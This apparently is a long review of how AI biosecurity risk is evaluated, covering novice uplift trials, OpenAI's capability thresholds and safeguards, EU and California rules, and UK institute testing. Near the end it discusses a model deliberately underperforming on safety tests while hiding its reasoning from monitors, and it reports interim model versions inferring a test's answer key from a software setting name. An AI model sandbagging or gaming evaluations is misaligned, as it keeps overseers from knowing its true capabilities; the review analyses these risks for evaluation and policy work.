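All three rows describe the same model, so its effect could be reported as tenfold or as a 25% gain. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs such tests, quotes a RAND-led paper that defines human uplift studies as measuring AI's effects on performance "relative to a status quo". But the status quo changes. Trials in 2025 compared AI with internet search, and by late 2026 anyone could also download a capable open-weight model.

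Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total change. If every new model raised the success rate by a quarter, no single release would look alarming, but four releases would multiply the rate by about 2.4. A developer deciding whether to release one model may need the last row of the table, while a government that wants to know how much AI has changed the danger needs one of the other rows.

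METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used an older model as the comparison in a pilot on machine learning. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result doesn't show how fast either group would have worked without AI.

### Five links between a score and harm

Five conditions must hold for a high score to mean that a novice could cause harm. They are listed in order from the most evidence to the least.

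| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model scores well on relevant tests | Strong, with several models above expert baselines |
| A person can get its help and use it | Good for questions and computer tasks |
| The person does better in a real laboratory | One large trial and a very small pilot, both inconclusive |
| The person overcomes the other obstacles, such as materials, skill, time and detection | Almost no direct tests |
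| Harm follows | Forecasts and expert opinion |

Nobody can ethically run an experiment on the last link, and researchers usually remove most of the obstacles in the fourth link so that they can measure the third. A trained biologist already has laboratory skills that a novice lacks, so results from novices may be a poor guide to how much a model would help a trained biologist.

### Novices working at a computer

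The best evidence on the second link comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and computer tasks from eight tests, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between internet search alone and search with AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, mostly one each. The AI models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

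With AI, the novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with search alone and 27.7% with AI, which was higher than the experts' score.

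The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Many participants checked the models' answers, but this can make the result worse if a novice doubts a correct answer.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the group without it scored 58.2% and the group with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, so the group without AI already had what a model might have helped them find. Some refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected this task, so access to the paper may not fully explain the result.

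Safeguards seemed to be a small obstacle. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them, though some may have had trouble without mentioning it. Several later models also refuse far more biology questions. A more serious limitation is that the results on written questions come from only ten people, some of whom may have been unusually good or bad at using AI.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

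Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested the third link in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

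Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with no protocols and no teaching beyond safety training. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The five tasks resembled parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Three were "core" tasks, and the main outcome was the share of people who completed all three. The table adds the rates for single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

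| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the bottom row, five people succeeded in the internet group and four in the AI group. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

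Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the actual rates were much lower, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect, but reasonably good evidence against the very large effect that many people expected.

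After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

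An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory points the same way but is far too small to be conclusive. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025) gave ten employees with no wet-lab experience a three-day task with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck.

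### Why high scores gave novices so little

The mid-2025 models outscored experts on several biology tests, yet they gave Active Site's novices little measurable advantage. One reason is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the facts that matter. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention. Novices also have more trouble recognising a bad answer, and may spend a week on a suggestion that an expert might dismiss immediately.

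Tacit knowledge is also easier to show than to describe, which may be why both groups in the trial rated YouTube their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The Los Alamos team had tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, but it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

The novices may not have used the models well, either. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have analyzed photographs of their experiments. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use might not have helped.

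Bad advice caused much of the failure in DNA assembly, where participants had to plan the work on a computer before starting at the bench. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

The new count changes the likely explanation for the failures. If 56 people had a good plan and 12 succeeded, the hands-on success rate was 21%, and a lack of manual skill looks like the main obstacle. If only 29 had a good plan, the rate was 41%, and much of the problem lay in planning, which a better model could fix. But the 29 may have been more capable than the others, so people who were handed a good plan might succeed less than 41% of the time.

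### Newer models and different laboratories

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly worded requests. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials for DNA assembly. If all 60 had received a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have raised the group's success rate from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is optimistic and covers only one task, and nobody has shown that newer models would achieve this result in a real trial.

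Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments with DNA. Turner argues that automation can reduce the practical skill a laboratory's users need, which would strengthen the third link even if the models' test scores stayed the same. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its failures, and its creators did not test how much it would help novices.

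Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, explains in a post for METR (2026) why such evidence tends to arrive late. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and developers released four leading models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench, which he puts at $2.9 million, so he sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger problem than money. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still track what people can do. That would work only if developers could tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do with open weights that people have already downloaded.

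A new trial at the University of Virginia will test whether AI helps students produce better laboratory protocols. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, about 150 biology students will write or fix protocols, some with a leading AI model and some with only a web search. Professionals who don't know which group a protocol came from will then try it in a real laboratory, so the students' manual skill can't explain any difference in how often the protocols work. The trial won't show whether the students could have carried out the protocols themselves, and the students will know more biology than Active Site's novices did.

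### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Even a large effect in a trial like Active Site's would leave the last two links untested. The participants received a working laboratory and all the materials, including some they didn't need, and they had no reason to hide their work. They also didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would face extra obstacles in each of these respects, but might also have much more than eight weeks, collaborators or prior training.

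Forecasts are a poor substitute for evidence here, but they make people's assumptions explicit. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the Active Site results came out: 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

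The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked about imaginary results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if 25% completed them and to 1.3% if half did. These answers lie close to a straight line,

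$$R \approx 0.2 + 0.02\,s,$$

where $R$ is the outbreak risk and $s$ the AI group's success rate, both in per cent. With a success rate of 5%, about two-thirds of the estimated risk is the constant 0.2, which doesn't depend on the novices at all. This makes sense, because a laboratory accident or an attack by a trained scientist doesn't require a capable novice. It also explains why a fivefold rise in novices' success only about doubled the estimated risk.

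The line describes opinions about an event with no close precedent, and those opinions varied so widely that the exact figures deserve little weight. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The more useful finding is that people who thought hard about the question expected risk to rise with uplift, but much less than proportionally.

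### Early warning or weak evidence

Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed this literature in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review covers benchmarks, human trials, safeguards and policy, and focuses on the gap between what the tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Turner speaks highly of the groups doing this work but questions how much their scores show about "what a person can actually do with a model", which the Virginia trial is meant to measure.

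There is a strong case for caution about inferring real-world risk from scores. Active Site's trial, the largest direct check on whether high scores lead to better laboratory work by novices, found a much smaller effect than forecasters expected. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a reprint of an article by Katelyn Jetelina, adds that AI mainly lowers barriers to knowledge. It is still unclear how much of the difficulty of causing harm lies in knowledge and how much in laboratory skill, equipment and time. If knowledge is a small part, even a model with a perfect score would add little to the risk.

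Others see scores as an early warning. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed results task by task and found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. Rising scores can be a reason to check safeguards before any harm occurs, even if they don't measure risk directly.

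*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people rely too much on novices' lack of laboratory experience as a protection against misuse. It distinguishes basic skills, such as handling liquids and keeping samples sterile, which take weeks to learn, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. In its view, the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

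The Active Site results give this argument some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, and nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks within eight weeks. But most failed at DNA assembly and virus production, so skills beyond the most basic were still an obstacle for people working alone. The trial also made those tasks easier than they would be outside it.

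*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. This is informed opinion, but experts can predict uplift poorly, as the virologists did for the Active Site trial.

The same article describes five cases in which Anthropic stopped users whose work could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were doing significant dual-use research and routinely evading its access controls, not as evidence of imminent threats that Claude had made possible. If the most dangerous users are trained researchers, a trial that finds no uplift among novices could miss the main risk. Righetti acknowledges that Active Site tested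 only one route to harm, and wants researchers to start designing trials with experts, although experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Laboratory uplift may follow test scores after a year or two, as models give better advice and people learn to use them, in which case today's scores are a valuable warning. But if manual skill and access to materials keep uplift low however good the advice becomes, those scores are a false alarm. The errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found make a delay more likely, at least for tasks with a large planning stage. A high score is therefore a good reason to run a trial and prepare safeguards, which take months to build, but a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack.

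### Accidents

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a report by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that accidents deserve more attention in a debate that mostly assumes someone intends harm. Laboratory accidents have already caused well-documented harm, in legitimate research as well as in weapons programmes. AI is also making advanced biology easier and drawing in more people. Some of them will work in what GovAI calls the "gray zone", which consists of hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and new companies whose intentions are harmless or unclear but who handle dangerous materials with little safety training or oversight.

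A small increase in activity can produce many more accidents if the newcomers are less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 established laboratories each have a 1% chance of an accident in a year. Together they would have ten accidents a year on average. If AI helped 200 new laboratories start work, each with a 5% chance, they would add another ten, doubling the number of accidents with only a fifth more laboratories.

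Benchmarks of legitimate research, such as LifeSciBench, bear more directly on the risk of accidents than on deliberate misuse, because the skills that make a model useful to scientists also attract new people to the work. There was a hint of this in Active Site's trial, where AI had no clear effect on how many novices finished the tasks, but more people in the AI group started them. Outside a supervised laboratory, people who can start an experiment but can't complete it properly are a safety concern.

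AI could also prevent accidents by spotting a dangerous step in a plan or by letting robots handle hazardous samples. GovAI presents the rise in total risk as a possibility, not a measured trend, and accepts that most accidents do far less damage than a successful attack could. Its case doesn't depend on accidents being the greater danger, because many precautions reduce both risks. Tracking dangerous materials, for example, makes them harder to lose or steal.

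GovAI proposes four measures to start with:

1. People who want access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities would first have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
2. A central register would collect reports of accidents and near misses in work that involves AI.
3. Insurers, research funders and investors would check a laboratory's biosafety before backing it.
4. Automated laboratories would follow standards for physical containment, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

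Besides helping with accidents, the register would collect data on what happens when people use AI models in ordinary laboratories. Researchers have test scores for dozens of models but very little data of this kind. Reports of near misses would begin to supply it without a trial.

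## Capability thresholds and the decisions that follow

AI developers decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. They describe these capability thresholds in words, for example as the ability to help a novice create a biological threat. Test results are numbers, so someone has to decide which score suggests that a model has reached a threshold, and what the company must do then.

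### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it can give novices (people with only a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention.

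OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents each model in a series from seeming harmless just because it adds little to the one before. But this baseline is awkward to test against, because no trial can give its comparison group the internet of 2021.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs security controls, and it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

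Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a first threshold at significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, in making and using biological weapons. A second threshold covered substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year set its critical level at help that would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google's definition is closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to test because it requires estimating harm as well as ability.

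### How a score becomes a classification

Each of OpenAI's automated tests has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical capability. OpenAI sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it hasn't even if the score passed the threshold, or ask for deeper evidence, such as a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

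The bars for High come from human experts. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives two scores for each test. The second counts every refusal as correct, so it is an upper limit on what the model could have scored.

| Test for High | Bar | Basis of the bar | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th-percentile expert | 55.8% | 63.1% |
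| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 80th-percentile expert | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Experts' consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th-percentile expert | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four bars, but it passed the one for tacit knowledge only because of how OpenAI counts refusals. The two scores on that test correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, and the difference is the 16 questions Astra refused. It would have needed to get ten of those right to reach 80%. Since it got 38 of the other 44 right, it would probably have passed if it had answered them, unless they were much harder.

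Meeting these bars shows that a model outperforms most experts on the test questions, but not that it can enable a novice to create a threat, which is what High means. OpenAI connects the two by hypothesizing that learning laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for novices, and acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. It is also considering retiring the last two tests in the table because they may be saturated.

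### The bars for protein and DNA design

The Critical threshold concerns new threats, so OpenAI can't assess it simply by comparing models with experts on questions about known procedures. It instead used the protein-binding and DNA-design tests, which it had already run on GPT-5.5. In the first, the model must pick which one of five proteins binds to a target. The second compares the model with a free program called Ledidi.

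In the June card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI proposed 50% correct answers as the threshold for concern on the protein test. It reasoned that errors compound over the steps of a project, so a major change in ability is most likely once the success rate per step is fairly high. On the DNA test, it set the threshold at beating Ledidi 80% of the time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 3.1% on the protein test and 13.6% on the DNA test.

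The compounding argument supports a high threshold, but not 50% in particular. Seven steps that each succeed 50% of the time would almost never all succeed, so by this argument 50% looks too low. However, a laboratory that can test all five candidates will find the right one without the model. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it needs three tests on average. A model whose first choice was right half the time would reduce that average to 2.25. How much this matters depends on what a test costs, which the 50% figure doesn't take into account.

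The scoring creates another problem. OpenAI reports the protein result as "pass@4", which normally means that a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right. A guesser who knew that exactly one candidate binds would then solve

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

of the problems and pass the 50% bar with no knowledge of biochemistry. OpenAI didn't tell the models how many candidates bind. But in September, it disclosed that some interim versions had worked it out from the name of a setting in the test software, which included the phrase "single_true". The low published scores suggest that this didn't raise any final result very much, but a false alarm was possible.

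The DNA bar has a clearer rationale. A model that only matches Ledidi, a free program, adds little to what anyone can already do, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did far worse than Ledidi, with a win rate of 13.6%. But a win rate ignores the size of each win. A model that narrowly beat Ledidi on 90% of the tasks would pass the bar, while one that produced far better sequences on 60% would not. The sequences are also judged by another program, which predicts how strongly they bind. OpenAI said it retired the test because a better score might only mean that a model had learned to copy the judging program's mistakes.

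OpenAI's accounts of the two bars also differ. In June, it published bars of 50% for the protein test and 80% for the DNA test. In September, it said that it had "in the past" used 30% and 90%, based on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own specialists, and didn't mention the June figures. A bar for concern that can be either 30% or 50% is at best a rough guess at where danger begins. The change didn't affect any classification, because the highest scores in either document were 7.6% on the protein test and 16.5% on the DNA test.

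### New tests for Critical

OpenAI replaced the two design tests with three that use unpublished experimental data, and kept the existing test on AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. In the AAV test, the model gets 5,000 protein sequences with known results and predicts how well 1,100 others will form a working virus shell. For the protein SHP2, it gets measurements for about half of 411 small changes and predicts the effects of the rest. The table gives Astra's best score from the versions OpenAI tested.

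| Test for Critical | Measure | Bar | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV shell | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Virus–host interaction | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | – | 12.58 |

These tests are better than the ones they replaced because they use real measurements, but their thresholds are still largely a matter of opinion. OpenAI calls setting the thresholds "difficult" for all three tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the test involving a virus that infects bacteria, it also used a statistical baseline built from earlier mutations.

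The AAV result was the closest to its bar. If the experts had set the bar at 0.50 instead of 0.60, both models would have passed. The evolution test scores are further from the bar than they look. If they are average natural-log probabilities per mutation, as is usual, a gap of 3.18 means Astra gave the mutations that occurred a probability about 24 times lower than the bar requires.

All four tests measure prediction skills that could help with biological design. None covers the other route to Critical, in which a model completes the whole process of making a threat by itself. The simulated laboratory test that Turner describes comes closer to covering it, but that test still has no threshold.

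### Bars set before their link to harm is known

A capability threshold chosen without evidence about harm may be so low that the developer restricts a useful model needlessly, or so high that the warning comes too late. Nobody can tell whether a threshold is too low or too high until someone compares benchmark scores with what people achieve using the models, and very few studies have done this.

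Such a bar can still usefully trigger a closer look. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out a new level of ability, but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached it. A low score is reassuring only if the test measures a skill that an attacker needs. A low score on the protein test is little reassurance about someone who can test many candidates in a laboratory.

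A bar also loses value if the company can move it once a model gets close. OpenAI changed its design tests while scores were far below the bars, which is the best time to do it. It would help if OpenAI published every change with its reasons, so that outsiders could judge whether the change was made for scientific reasons or for the company's convenience.

### The precautionary argument

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and do multi-step research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High capability anyway and activated the safeguards for that level. Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out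 that the model needed them.

A simple calculation shows the logic. Let $p$ be the probability that the model really is dangerous, $L$ the expected loss if it is and has no extra safeguards, $e$ the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent, and $C$ their cost. The safeguards are worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards cost $10 million and, if the model is dangerous, would prevent half of an expected loss of $5 billion. They are worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.4%, so a developer that waited for definitive evidence would act far too late.

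One objection to this reasoning is that if the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it justifies restricting almost any model. Safeguards take money to build, and they also block or delay legitimate research, some of which could protect people from disease. False refusals already frustrate working biologists.

The safeguards may also prevent less harm than their designers hope. If an attacker can easily switch to an open-weight model that is almost as good, $e$ might be 1% instead of 50%. In the example, the safeguards would then be worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeded 20%. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when a model is clearly ahead of the freely available alternatives.

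Later evidence didn't settle whether OpenAI was right about ChatGPT agent, because Active Site's trial from the same summer was inconclusive. The best reply to the critics is that safeguards take time to build and test. A developer that starts too early wastes some money and annoys some users, but it has working safeguards when a model needs them. That reply is more convincing if the developer also restricts legitimate users less, for example by giving vetted scientists fuller access.

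### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2

OpenAI applied the same classification to its later flagship models, including the reasoning version of GPT-5, for which it explicitly followed the example of ChatGPT agent. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extends the classification to all three models in that family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
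| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | Treated as High |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Treated as High |
| June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Results "met our threshold" for High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Reaches" High, and treated as High as a precaution |
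| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | "Meet" the High threshold |

The wording became firmer over time, but the reasoning changed less. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says in the summary that the model reaches High, but in the detailed section it says it is treating the model as High as a precaution. A reader who saw only the summary would think OpenAI had stronger evidence than it did.

The November classification didn't follow a jump in ability. SecureBio found no distinct step change in GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz notes that its scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical ones. He doubts that the model belongs at Critical for biology but isn't sure.

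OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity suggests what a Critical rating in biology might lead to. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached Critical for cybersecurity and that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September, it confirmed the rating and released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards so far. A Critical rating therefore won't necessarily keep a model off the market. The release alone doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rule, because the 2025 framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards.

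There is also some doubt about who does this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

The 2021 comparison keeps the High threshold fixed as models improve, but another provision in the framework could weaken the safeguards tied to a classification. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may reduce its own. It would first have to rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

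### Trusted access to GPT-Rosalind

A High classification requires safeguards but leaves OpenAI some choice about which ones. OpenAI can make the model refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, or restrict who has access. For GPT-5.6, which anyone can use, OpenAI combined refusal training with classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological abilities for trusted users.

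OpenAI's main safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is restricted access. It checks that an applicant has a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research and the ability to control who logs in. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. Selected government bodies can apply through a separate route for work such as public-health preparedness. Approved customers must limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders.

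After granting access, OpenAI watches for signs of misuse using automated classifiers, account and customer information and, in some cases, specialist review. It can ask a customer for more information, or restrict or revoke the customer's access. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully enable a biological weapon. But OpenAI chose not to give this model the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time in its more widely available models.

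The case for leaving out real-time blocking is that vetted customers should rarely make harmful requests. In the earlier invented example, where one request in 10,000 was harmful, a filter blocked about 105 legitimate requests for every harmful one. If vetting reduced the harmful share to one in a million, the same filter would block about 10,500 legitimate requests for every harmful one, obstructing scientists' work with very little benefit.

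Monitoring can identify a dangerous user, but a scientist with bad intentions, or someone who stole a scientist's login, might get what they wanted before OpenAI reacted. Vetting works well against the novices in the definition of High, who would struggle to pass as a research institute. It works less well against a malicious expert inside an approved organisation, who would also be better able to use the model's answers.

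GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking, but that may have changed with GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI's October addendum has a section on "Model behavior and system safeguards", whereas the June card had one on model-level boundaries.

### Legal duties to evaluate

The EU AI Act now requires some such evaluations, which until recently were voluntary. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to have. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

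Article 92 of the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a provider's information isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

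Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't name a biology benchmark or set a passing score. A code of practice gives more detailed guidance, but companies still choose most of their tests and thresholds. The law can therefore require a company to carry out and document an evaluation, but it doesn't establish how a score relates to harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. According to the website TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A compute threshold is easy to apply, but a small model with specialised biology training could fall below it and still be more useful to an attacker than a large general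 model.

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both laws. The framework defines its second and third risk tiers for biology in almost the same words as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. However, it covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI therefore uses nearly the same capability thresholds for harms of very different sizes. A model could fall short of High and still help someone, such as a person with more than basic training, cause an incident that the laws are meant to prevent.

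### Government requests and testing institutes

Governments also influence releases informally. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans for the models and their capabilities. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. This gave officials a say in the release without a published score or threshold that outsiders could examine.

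The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models for dangerous abilities, including in biology and chemistry. In its published work on GPT-6 Astra, it studied whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, a separate question that still affects the biology results. The institute estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with about four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what to include in its written reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%.

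These abilities could make it harder to detect a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test. If Astra gave a wrong answer about biology on purpose without writing down why, an evaluator who read its reasoning might see only an ordinary mistake. The Preparedness Framework proposes using a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability when this is a concern. Counting refusals as correct answers makes the estimate more cautious, but it doesn't account for deliberate wrong answers.

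The institute didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitoring. It had limited time and couldn't finish testing the model as an agent, which is how a model would carry out a long biology project. A government institute can assess a model more independently than its developer can, but only if it gets enough access and time before release.
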